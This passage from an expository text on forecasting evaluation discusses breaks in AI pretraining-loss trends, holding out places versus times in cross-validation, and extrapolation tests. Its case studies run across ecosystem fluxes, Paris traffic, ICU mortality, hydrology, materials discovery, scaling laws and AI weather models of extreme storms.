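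A second break appeared in a different measure in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of unseen data. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each successive piece of text, the same kind of score that Dawid used for sequences of forecasts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

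At the end of 2025, several years of fairly steady progress supported extrapolating the old trend. Nine months after the bend, that forecast would have been off by about 0.10, as much as the loss had previously fallen in four and a half years.

People disagree about what the bend means. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that it could be a one-off, with OpenAI having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The faster trend could also last, especially if AI speeds up research. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. The loss will fall by 0.156 over the next year if the new trend continues, but by 0.022 if the old one returns. A backtest on these 13 models cannot show which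 explanation is right, because both fit the same past.

The way OpenAI measured the loss may also have contributed to the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of unseen data is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, and the figures may not be adjusted for this. The change could distort the slow trend before 2026, but it came too early to explain the rapid fall afterwards.

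The dates of the breaks depend on the measure used. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who tracked only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

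Even the number of breaks is open to dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), notes that on Epoch AI's index the pace of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. These could be separate accelerations, or the same change in training methods reaching the companies at different times. If they are the same change, forecasters have seen only one such break on that index, which is far too few to estimate how often breaks occur.

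## Does accuracy in later periods carry over to new places?

An analyst can't yet test a model on data from after the next regime change, but can often test it on data from other places. To estimate the error at places without records, the analyst can leave some of the existing sites out of the training data and test the model on them. A rolling-origin evaluation that trains and tests on the same sites can greatly underestimate the error at a new place, even if nothing changes over time.

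### What a model learns about a known site

Suppose the outcome at site $s$ and time $t$ is

$$y_{s,t}=g(x_{s,t})+u_s+\varepsilon_{s,t}$$

Here $g$ is the effect of the inputs, which is the same everywhere, and $\varepsilon_{s,t}$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The site effect $u_s$ is the constant amount by which outcomes at site $s$ tend to lie above or below the value given by $g$. Site effects average zero and have standard deviation $\tau$ across sites.

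To keep the algebra short, suppose the model has already learned $g$ exactly. At a known site with $n$ past observations, it can estimate $u_s$ by averaging the $n$ differences between the outcomes and $g(x)$. At a new site it has no such record, and its best guess for the site effect is zero. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{known site: }\ \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\qquad\qquad\text{new site: }\ \sigma^2+\tau^2$$

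With $\tau=3$, $\sigma=1$ and $n=100$, the RMSE is about 1.00 at a known site and 3.16 at a new one.

The formula for a known site does not contain $\tau$, so a rolling-origin evaluation at known sites would give the same score whether the sites were identical or very different. Using ten times as many origins would measure the 1.00 more precisely but would provide no information about the 3.16.

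Such an evaluation can also favour the model that does worse at new sites. Suppose elevation explains 8 of the 9 units of variance in the site effects. One model uses each site's own past average, and another uses elevation instead. At known sites, the site-average model has an RMSE of about 1.00 and the elevation model about 1.41, because elevation does not explain the last unit of variance. At new sites, the elevation model's RMSE is still 1.41, but the site-average model's rises to 3.16. A flexible model can have the same weakness even without site names as inputs, because coordinates or other fixed inputs can identify each site.

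Gouveia, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)*, estimated daily temperatures across Rio de Janeiro from inputs such as elevation and built-up land, with a separate site effect for each weather station. Two stations about 250 metres apart, one official and one privately owned, differed by about 1.2°C in their daily median temperatures but hardly at all in their daily maximums. Part of a site effect can therefore come from the instrument or its exact position. When a test leaves out a station with a biased thermometer, that bias counts as prediction error, even if the prediction is close to the true temperature.

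### Holding out times, places or both

A time period can have its own effect, as when a dry year affects every site. Suppose we add a year effect with a standard deviation of 2 to the formula. The error then depends on whether the training data include the site, the year, both or neither.

| Held out | Name of the design | Expected squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither as a whole | Random split | 1 | 1.00 |
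| Times | Leave-time-out | 1 + 4 | 2.24 |
| Places | Leave-location-out | 1 + 9 | 3.16 |
| Both | Leave-location-and-time-out | 1 + 4 + 9 | 3.74 |

Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues compared these designs in *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection* (2018), using data on air temperature in Antarctica and soil moisture on a US farm. Random k-fold cross-validation gave an $R^2$ of 0.9 for air temperature. Results differed considerably between random cross-validation and the other three designs, which they called target-oriented.

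*A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) describes how to hold out places and times together. In each round, the analyst removes one group of places and one block of time from the training data, then tests the model on the removed places during the removed block. With ten groups of places and five blocks of time, each round trains on 72% of the data and tests on 2%. The remaining 26% goes unused in that round because it shares either a place or a time with the test data.

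The last error in the table follows from the other three, since 5 + 10 − 1 = 14, but only because the site and year effects add up. A drought might change how plants respond to heat in one region but not in another, and then only a test on new places at new times would include the full error.

Leave-time-out designs often train on data from both before and after the test block. A forecaster can instead use rolling origins and, at each origin, fit the model to data up to that moment from all but one group of places. The model can then be scored on later data from the training places, on earlier data from the places left out, and on later data from the places left out. If each group is left out in turn, every place is tested as both a known place and a new one, so differences between the scores do not come from comparing different places.

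Test sets that combine places with times do not test a model on new places if the training data still include those places. *Inference for extreme spatial temperature events in a changing climate* (2021), a study of Irish summer temperatures, combined 30 clusters of stations with three sets of weeks to make 90 test folds. If the analyst leaves out only one fold at a time, the training data still contain the same stations in other weeks, so a model can learn their site effects. Each set of weeks contained every third week of the summer, which keeps long-term changes in the training data but does not test the model on later years.

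The number of places to leave out depends on where the predictions are needed. For estimates between existing monitoring sites, Watson, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction and Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data*, recommend leaving out one location at a time, which keeps the rest of the network almost as dense as it will be in use. Predictions for a region without monitors need a harder test, and statisticians disagree about how far the test sites should be from the training sites. As early as 1986, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed testing river models on other basins and in other climates.

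The number of sites limits how much we can learn from any design. If site effects are normally distributed and the estimated $\tau$ is 3, the 95% interval for the true $\tau$ runs from about 2.1 to 5.5 with ten sites and from about 2.5 to 3.9 with 40, however many years of data each site has. These intervals apply only to new sites of the same kind as those in the data.

### Ecosystem fluxes in later years and at new sites

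The FLUXtrapolation benchmark by Fries and colleagues tests models on later years at known tower sites, on randomly chosen new sites and on the warmest sites, and shows how much accuracy can fall between these tests. The models use 13 inputs, including air temperature, sunlight, vegetation type and satellite measurements, to predict evapotranspiration, carbon uptake through photosynthesis, and the net exchange of carbon dioxide. The data are hourly and run from 2015 to 2022.

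The test on later years was a fixed-origin evaluation. It used sites with at least five years of data, with 2015–2018 for training and 2019–2022 for testing. Each of the other two tests held out 40 of the 207 sites and used the rest for training.

They calculated an RMSE for each test site, or for each site and year in the test on later years. The median is the error in a typical case, and the 90th percentile is the error exceeded in the worst tenth of cases. The table gives results for evapotranspiration from five of the seven models, in hundredths of a millimetre of water per hour. XGBoost and the multilayer perceptron are the kinds of model used in the earlier examples, and Group DRO is a neural network trained to reduce its loss on the groups of data where that loss is highest.

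| Model | Median hourly error: later years | New sites | Warmest sites | 90th-percentile weekly error: later years | New sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Linear regression | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Constant prediction | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

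The lowest median hourly error rose from 3.9 in later years to 4.7 at new sites and 5.6 at the warmest sites. The rise is much smaller than in the example with site effects, probably because the inputs explain many of the differences between sites and the errors at known sites are already large. If the site-effect formula applied exactly, an increase from 3.9 to 4.7 would imply unexplained site effects with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

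The errors also grew most for a site's average annual level, as expected from the formula. XGBoost's median error for that level rose from 0.67 in later years to 1.1 at both the randomly chosen new sites and the warmest ones. Its error for daily departures from a site's usual seasonal pattern rose less, from 1.6 to 1.8 at the randomly chosen sites and 1.9 at the warmest.

Group DRO's accuracy in later years did not carry over to the warmest sites. In later years it tied with XGBoost for the lowest 90th-percentile weekly error, at 3.5, and was clearly better than linear regression. At the warmest sites its error was 7.3, compared with 4.8 for linear regression, and was higher than that of a constant prediction. At the median warm site, Group DRO and linear regression had almost the same weekly error, 3.0 and 3.1, so the failure was concentrated at a minority of sites. With 40 test sites, the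 90th percentile depends mainly on the worst few, so another selection of warm sites could give a noticeably different figure.

Group DRO did poorly mostly on the level and seasonal pattern. Its 90th-percentile error for a warm site's average level was 5.7, compared with 3.8 for linear regression. For daily departures from the seasonal pattern, its error was slightly lower than linear regression's, at 2.6 compared with 2.8.

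The three tests use different sets of sites, so error may rise partly because some sites are harder to predict than others. Comparing a model's error with that of a constant prediction is a rough way to check this. The best model's median hourly error was 42% of the constant prediction's error in later years, 49% at new sites and 51% at the warmest sites. By this measure, the warmest sites were only slightly harder than the randomly chosen new sites for the best model, but much harder for Group DRO.

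### Separating the two kinds of shift

Fries and colleagues estimated covariate shift and conditional shift as follows.

1. Train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. If it is right only about half the time, the inputs are very similar. Higher accuracy indicates more covariate shift.
2. Fit a prediction model to one part of the training data and measure its RMSE on another part.
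3. Measure the same model's RMSE on the test data, giving each case a weight of $(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the case comes from the test data. A case with $s=0.8$ gets a weight of 0.25, and one with $s=0.2$ gets a weight of 4. This gives the test data roughly the same mix of inputs as the training data.
4. Compare the two errors. The percentage increase that remains is the estimate of conditional shift.

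| Outcome | Later years | New sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Photosynthesis | 14% | 17% | 2% |
| Net carbon dioxide exchange | 9% | 9% | 3% |

Later years had conditional shift for all three outcomes, not only for evapotranspiration. Fries and colleagues note that the inputs omit important influences, such as the properties of the soil and the undergrowth. Earlier data from a site help account for influences that stay constant there, but soil moisture and undergrowth can change from year to year. In the notation used earlier, such a change would be an effect specific to one site in one year, which data from previous years cannot reveal.

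The percentages cover only conditions that occur in both the training and test data. Fries and colleagues excluded test cases with $s$ above 0.9, which leaves out the hours at warm sites that least resemble the training data. The percentages also depend on the choice of reference. When they weighted both data sets towards their shared inputs, the estimate for photosynthesis at the warmest sites rose from 2% to 8%. A low percentage at these sites is therefore weak evidence that the relation stays the same in hot conditions.

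### Traffic in new districts and later months

Jurado, Wemmert and Reiminger (2026), in *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital*, tested districts and months separately. They trained a neural network on data from 2022–2025 to estimate traffic on Paris road segments without a usable counter, based on the type of road, the time and the counts recorded elsewhere in the same hour. The network does not forecast future traffic. Only 1,573 of the city's 32,163 road segments have a usable counter.

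They divided the city into eight regions and held out all the counters in one region at a time. In each round they also held out some counters scattered over the other regions. Several counters can share one published series, so they kept those counters together in either the training or the test data. This ensured that no test counter had an identical copy in the training data.

At held-out counters in districts where other counters remained, the average $R^2$ was 0.89 and the MAE was 297 vehicles an hour, about a quarter of the mean flow. In districts where every counter was held out, the average $R^2$ fell to 0.74 and the MAE rose by about 20% to 355 vehicles an hour, about a third of the mean flow. The fall in $R^2$ is partly due to two central districts where traffic varies little and $R^2$ was below 0.4.

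A comparison of simpler versions shows that the choice of model can depend on where it will be used. The network can be used with or without a baseline, which is the median flow for the given road type and time.

| Model | MAE, district with counters | MAE, district without counters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 401 | 415 |
| Network alone | 291 | 395 |
| Network with baseline | 296 | 368 |

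The network alone beats the baseline by 110 vehicles an hour in districts with counters, but by only 20 in districts without them. Adding the baseline to the network makes no real difference in districts with counters. It seems to help in districts without them, where it reduced the error in six of the eight regions, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. These results are for a version with three network layers, and the final version has two.

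Jurado and colleagues tested the unchanged model on later months, from January to August 2026. They hid a quarter of the counters at a time and estimated the hidden readings from the rest. The error relative to the mean flow stayed within the range for the same months of 2022–2025, except in January and February, when it was just above that range.

However, the model had been trained on earlier readings from these same counters. In tests of this kind, its MAE is about 100 vehicles an hour, compared with roughly 300 to 350 at counters left out of training. Jurado and colleagues caution that the two figures are not comparable, but a large difference in this direction would be expected if the model had learned each counter's usual level. The test supports using the model in 2026 at places included in its training data. It does not show how accurate the model was that year in a district without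 counters, because Jurado and colleagues did not test that combination.

Even the test on new districts includes only streets that have counters, which are mostly busy. Local streets make up about half of the city's road segments, but only 19 of the counters in that test were on them. At those counters, the error was about half of the mean flow.

### Later patients and other hospitals

Medical researchers make the same distinction, calling a test on later patients at the same hospital temporal validation and a test on patients elsewhere geographic validation. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, geographic validation usually involves larger differences, because both the patients and the way staff interpret and measure the inputs and outcomes vary between places. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed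 or validated using clustered data* uses the term internal-external cross-validation for leaving out one hospital or region at a time.

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a neural network to predict which patients still in intensive care after 48 hours would die in hospital. They trained it on patients from one Boston hospital, mostly treated in 2008–2016, and tested it on later patients there and on 54,696 patients at 205 other US hospitals.

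Accuracy here is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.900 on Boston patients from around 2017–2019 and 0.896 on those from around 2020–2022, but 0.809 on patients at the other hospitals. Those patients' data come from 2014–2015, within the training period, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the drop.

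Testing only on later patients would also have made two models look almost equally good. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was only 0.012 and 0.010 behind the network in the two later periods in Boston, but 0.080 behind at the other hospitals. When Uddin and colleagues revised the network to identify directly which measurement each number represented, its AUROC also rose less on the latest Boston patients (by 0.050) than elsewhere (by 0.110).

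Differences in record-keeping probably account for some of the drop. Boston staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, for 99% of patients, but the other hospitals' records included it for only 65%. The network's AUROC at the other hospitals was 0.852 for patients with this measurement and 0.775 for those without it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients were.

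The predicted risks were also less reliable at the other hospitals. Uddin and colleagues measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 if they are too extreme. After an adjustment based on Boston data, the slope was 0.90–0.98 in Boston and 0.72 at the other hospitals. With no other error, a slope of 0.72 would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 11%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% had an actual risk of about 83%.

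Performance at any one hospital can also differ from the average for the 205. Among the 115 hospitals with enough patients for a separate estimate, a quarter had an AUROC below 0.776 and a quarter above 0.858, though chance accounts for some of this spread. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a good result at a new location does not make a model valid everywhere, and recommends testing across many locations and over time.

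Few of these tests use later data from a new place. For example, *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* refitted 16 models without each of seven regions in turn, and separately without the last 28 days of data. Uddin and colleagues likewise had no later patients from the other hospitals. A hospital that adopts such a model today would be using it in both a new place and a later period.

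### When temporal results do carry over

Accuracy in later periods is a good guide to accuracy in new places if the inputs explain nearly all the differences between places, so that $\tau$ in the formula is small compared with $\sigma$. In *A Bayesian Multisource Fusion Model for Spatiotemporal PM2.5 in an Urban Setting*, Riley, Piel and colleagues (2025) found something close to this for monthly levels of fine-particle pollution in London. They held out each of six years in turn and, separately, each of six areas. A model based only on inputs, such as the output of air-quality simulations, had an RMSE of 0.21 for the years and 0.20 for the areas, on a logarithmic scale. A fuller model that also estimated patterns over space and time had an RMSE of 0.19 for the years and 0.22 for the areas.

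Without any inputs, the model had an error of 0.35 on new years and 0.27 in new areas, so new places are not always harder than new times. Pollution in London rises and falls across the whole city, so nearby stations can help fill in a missing area, but no station has data for a missing year. The London results are limited as evidence about forecasting because Riley and colleagues trained on years both before and after the test year, and because one of their inputs had already been corrected using readings from ground monitors, possibly including those they held out.

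Whether results carry over also depends on what the score measures. A site effect that raises the odds of death equally for every patient at a hospital makes their predicted risks wrong but doesn't change their ranking within that hospital. Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, found a similar pattern among 14,857 patients with heart failure at 90 hospitals in Ontario. For patients with the same characteristics, the risk of dying within a year ranged from about 17% to 29% across 95% of the hospitals. The effects of age, blood pressure and the other inputs hardly varied between hospitals, or between the two study periods, 1999–2001 and 2004–2005.

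*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports similar results. The AUROC was 0.793 for later patients, 0.786 for patients in North East England when the model was fitted without data from that region, and 0.803 for patients in London when it was fitted without London data. The predicted risks were less consistent. The odds of the outcome were about 33% higher than predicted for later patients and 58% higher in London, but close to the prediction in the North East. A doctor could therefore rely on the temporal result more for identifying the patients at greatest risk than for telling a patient their actual risk.

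A few measurements from the new place can also remove much of the difference. With $m$ observations from a new site, and a model that weights them correctly, the expected squared error becomes

$$\sigma^2+\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+m/\sigma^2}$$

In the original example, with $\tau=3$ and $\sigma=1$, the RMSE falls from 3.16 with no observations to 1.38 with one and 1.09 with five. Real measurements usually help less, because neighbouring observations share much of their noise and a site effect can vary with the season. For example, five days of readings in July may be of little use for estimating a site's level in January.

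## Can the data be ordered by something other than time?

Rolling-origin evaluation sorts cases by date, but the procedure works with any quantity that can be ordered. An analyst who needs predictions for years wetter than any on record can sort past years by rainfall, fit a model to the drier ones and test it on slightly wetter ones. The test of ecosystem models on the warmest sites was a single step of this kind.

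### One step beyond the training range

Let $z$ be the quantity that will go beyond its observed range, such as rainfall. The procedure is as follows.

1. Sort the cases by $z$, and choose a first cut-off $c$ and a step $\delta$.
2. Fit the model to all cases with $z\le c$.
3. Predict the outcomes of the cases with $z$ between $c$ and $c+\delta$, and record the losses.
4. Raise the cut-off by $\delta$, so that the cases just tested join the training data, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cases remain.
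5. Average the losses within each step, then over the steps.

With $K$ cut-offs $c_1,\dots,c_K$, the result is

$$E(\delta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{c_k<z_i\le c_k+\delta}L\big(y_i,\ \hat f_{c_k}(x_i)\big)$$

where $\hat f_{c_k}$ is the model fitted up to cut-off $c_k$ and $n_k$ is the number of test cases in that step. $E(\delta)$ estimates the method's error up to a distance $\delta$ beyond its training range. Like a forecast horizon, the step should match the distance that the real predictions have to cover. For a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude, such as computing power, each step can multiply the cut-off by a constant.

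Suppose a fifth of the annual rainfall in a basin (the land that drains into a river) reaches the river, and soil and plants take up the rest. Above 1,000 mm of rain, the soil can hold no more, so all the additional rain reaches the river. One method of predicting the river's flow estimates the share of rain that reaches the river and applies it to the next year. Another repeats the flow from the training year with the most similar rainfall. The table shows their predictions, with errors in brackets, all in millimetres.

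| Wettest training year | Test year | Actual flow | Constant share | Most similar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 800 | 160 | 160 (0) | 140 (20) |
| 800 | 900 | 180 | 180 (0) | 160 (20) |
| 900 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 (0) | 180 (20) |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 300 | 220 (80) | 200 (100) |

The second method cannot predict a flow above the highest one in its training data. Random forests have the same weakness, because they average training outcomes. Neural networks do not have this limit, but *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that they make almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, so their predictions are almost unconstrained where there are no data.

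If 1,000 mm is the wettest year on record, the evaluation contains only the first three rows. It correctly favours the constant share, but it gives an expected error of zero for a year with 1,100 mm, when the real error is 80. As with identical pasts before a change of regime, no analysis of the recorded years could have revealed the threshold, though knowledge of the soil could have.

More successful steps would not solve this problem, because the next step always lies further out than those already tested. The analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the evaluation to believe that the same mechanism will still operate there.

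Neighbouring readings can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, such as 29.9°C in one hour and 30.1°C in the next, so the analyst may also need to hold out whole sites or years.

### Klemeš's four tests

Hydrologists proposed tests of this kind decades ago. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) sets out a scheme of four tests, in which a harder task calls for a harder test.

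| Test | Fit the model to | Test it on | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period in the same basin | Use in that basin under similar conditions |
| Differential split-sample | For example, dry years | Wet years in the same basin | Use in that basin after a similar change of climate |
| Proxy-basin | One basin | A neighbouring basin | Use in a similar basin without flow records |
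| Proxy-basin differential | Dry years in one basin | Wet years in a neighbouring basin | Use in a similar basin without records after a similar change |

Klemeš presented the scheme as a way to organise standard techniques and called even complete success "a necessary, rather than a sufficient, condition" for a model's adequacy. A model that predicts well across a change from dry to wet years has been tested only on as much change as the record contains, and future climates may differ more.

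Modellers were slow to adopt the scheme. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (Refsgaard and Knudsen, 1996) used it to compare three models on three basins in Zimbabwe. Biondi et al. (2012) found that hydrologists still rarely applied validation protocols in practical cases. According to *A framework for testing the ability of models to project climate change*, researchers typically did not test climate-impact models beyond current conditions.

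Interest in the differential test grew from the 2010s, according to *Technical Note* (Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues, 2021). In 2012 Coron and colleagues generalised the test by fitting a model to each period in a record and testing it on every other period of the same length. This produces many pairs of periods, some with similar climates and others with contrasting ones. Other researchers found that a failure can be hard to interpret, because it may be due to how the analyst fitted the model rather than to the model's structure.

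Repeated fitting is also impractical for complex models that experts adjust by hand. Nicolle and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one fit to at least 20 years of data. The analyst calculates the relative error in each year's total flow and checks whether the errors are correlated with temperature, rainfall or humidity. If a model overestimates flow more in warmer years, for example, its errors could grow in a warmer climate. In 21 French basins, the test found trends that closely matched those from Coron's procedure, with much less computing. However, it looks for a dependence on climate within the record, so a model could pass and still fail beyond a threshold like the one at 1,000 mm.

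### New materials and drugs

Researchers who search for new materials want predictions for substances unlike those they have already measured. Random k-fold cross-validation tends to overestimate how well a model will predict them. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which describes a commercial platform for materials research, explains that scientists often measure many small variations on a few successful materials, so most test cases have close relatives in the training data. Repeated measurements of one material cause the same problem. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) gives the example of a compound measured at several temperatures. A model can interpolate between the temperatures unless the test holds out every entry for that compound.

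*Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes the two main alternatives to ordering by time. Meredig and colleagues grouped materials by similarity and left out one group at a time, which is called leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation. Xiong and colleagues divided the data by the property they wanted to predict and tested on a range of values missing from the training data.

Holding out a cluster of unfamiliar materials doesn't necessarily test predictions of unusual properties. For example, if the training clusters have typical strengths of 10, 20 and 40, a held-out cluster with a typical strength of 30 tests predictions for a new kind of material but not for a record strength. The results also depend on how the analyst forms the clusters. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues, 2022) examines the effect of uneven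 cluster sizes and recommends transforming the data before clustering. Groups based on chemistry are easier to interpret than clusters. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) leaves out one element, period or group of the periodic table at a time.

*Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of property values above the training range. Its method learns how a property changes with the difference between two substances, instead of predicting each substance separately. The method found a larger share of the substances with values above the range than models without this feature did, by a factor of 3 for materials and 2.5 for molecules. The substances it flagged were also more likely to have such values, by a factor of 2 for materials and 1.5 for molecules. These ratios show clear progress,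 but the method could still miss most of the best materials, since a threefold gain could mean finding 15% of them instead of 5%.

In drug discovery, researchers often train on older publications and test on newer ones. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) argues that this split protects less than commonly assumed, because chemists may publish on one series of compounds for a decade and the same core structures, or scaffolds, then appear on both sides of the cut-off date. One of the study's 11 stress tests withholds the 20% of scaffolds least similar to the rest, regardless of date. The strictest test uses data from other laboratories on other biological targets.

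Even a well-chosen test set may not resemble the compounds that a model will select. *A decision theoretic approach to model evaluation in computational drug discovery* (2018) points out that drug discovery is a search for the best candidate, not a passive prediction task. If chemists make only the ten compounds with the highest predicted values among 100,000, they will tend to pick ones that the model overestimates. The model's average error on all compounds in an unfamiliar cluster would not show this overestimation.

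### From small AI models to large ones

Training a large AI model is expensive, so developers often predict its performance from smaller models. They commonly use a scaling law, a formula such as

$$L(C)=L_\infty+aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on unseen data and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much computing power the developer used. Fitting the formula to small models and scoring its prediction for a larger one is forward chaining along computing power.

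Such predictions can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models trained with at most $3\times10^{18}$ operations. It then predicted the losses of five later models, the largest trained with 113 times as much computation, with a mean error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. For language models, *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced the Farseer formula, which predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%. Its average error over the larger test models was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older Chinchilla law. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% for models of up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on new mixtures of data.

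These percentages should be judged against the size of the improvement being forecast. If ten times the computation lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.90, a forecast of no improvement would be only about 5% too high, and an error of 0.5% would equal about a tenth of the improvement.

Errors can also grow quickly with distance. Let $C=1$ stand for the smallest model in a fit and $C=10$ for the largest. The laws $1.5+1.5C^{-0.2}$ and $1+2C^{-0.141}$ differ by less than 0.01 over that range, so noisy data could hardly distinguish them. Because their irreducible losses differ, their predictions are 0.05 apart at $C=100$, 0.12 at $C=1{,}000$ and 0.19 at $C=10{,}000$. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to separate samples of 128 training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, agreed near the data but gave widely varying irreducible losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that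 small-scale laws extrapolated well over one order of magnitude but warned against using distant extrapolations to choose between models.

Developers usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the computation of those in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) varied this gap in computation and predicted the chance that a model would solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The predictions were reliable for one or 100 attempts if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's computation, and for 10,000 attempts if it had at least about a thirtieth.

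On a hard benchmark, small models may solve too few problems to show a trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets more information from them by adding hints of varying strength. It fits accuracy to computing power and hint level together, using only the smallest models in a family, then predicts how the largest ones will score without hints. The method also assumes that removing hints has a regular effect on models outside the fit.

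Small-to-large prediction works well partly because researchers can keep the design and training method nearly the same within a model family and change mainly the scale. The step to reasoning models also changed the training method, so it did not meet that condition.

### Removing strong storms from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly by controlling which weather an AI model learned from. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

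Sun and colleagues trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather, for 1979–2015. They trained five models on each version. The first version was the full data. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the second left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed 25% of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. The third left out the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. The fourth removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, and the fifth only from the North Atlantic.

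The test set was 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The models trained on the full data, or on data with random gaps, forecast these storms fairly well. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, these models predicted that the storm would weaken. All three kinds of model had similar accuracy on global weather and on weaker cyclones, so an ordinary test on later years would not have revealed the difference.

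The training data of the models that failed already included many low-pressure storms outside the tropics, with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the condensation of water vapour. Sorting by a single quantity, such as pressure, can therefore place cases with different mechanisms next to each other. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped more. Models trained without western Pacific examples still predicted that the storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on all the data.

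The experiment covers one model, now several years old, trained on weak storms and tested on Category 5. Because the experiment skipped the categories in between, it cannot show how accuracy declines as storms get stronger than those in the training data. A chain that tested on Category 3 first, then added those storms to the training data and tested on Category 4, would show whether the model fails as soon as storms exceed its training range or only when they are much stronger.

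A real storm provided a similar test in April 2024. About 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, while the maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this success to the models learning from similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker local storms.

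To test the explanation, they trained GraphCast further on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. This shows that rainfall elsewhere affected the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the model learned from the altered data that even the wettest such storms stop at 30 mm. It would not have learned this false limit if those storms had been left out, as in the cyclone experiment.

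Poor forecasts of extreme events can also have causes other than a failure to extrapolate. For five storms that brought roughly 90 to 100 mm, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underprediction to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small-scale features.

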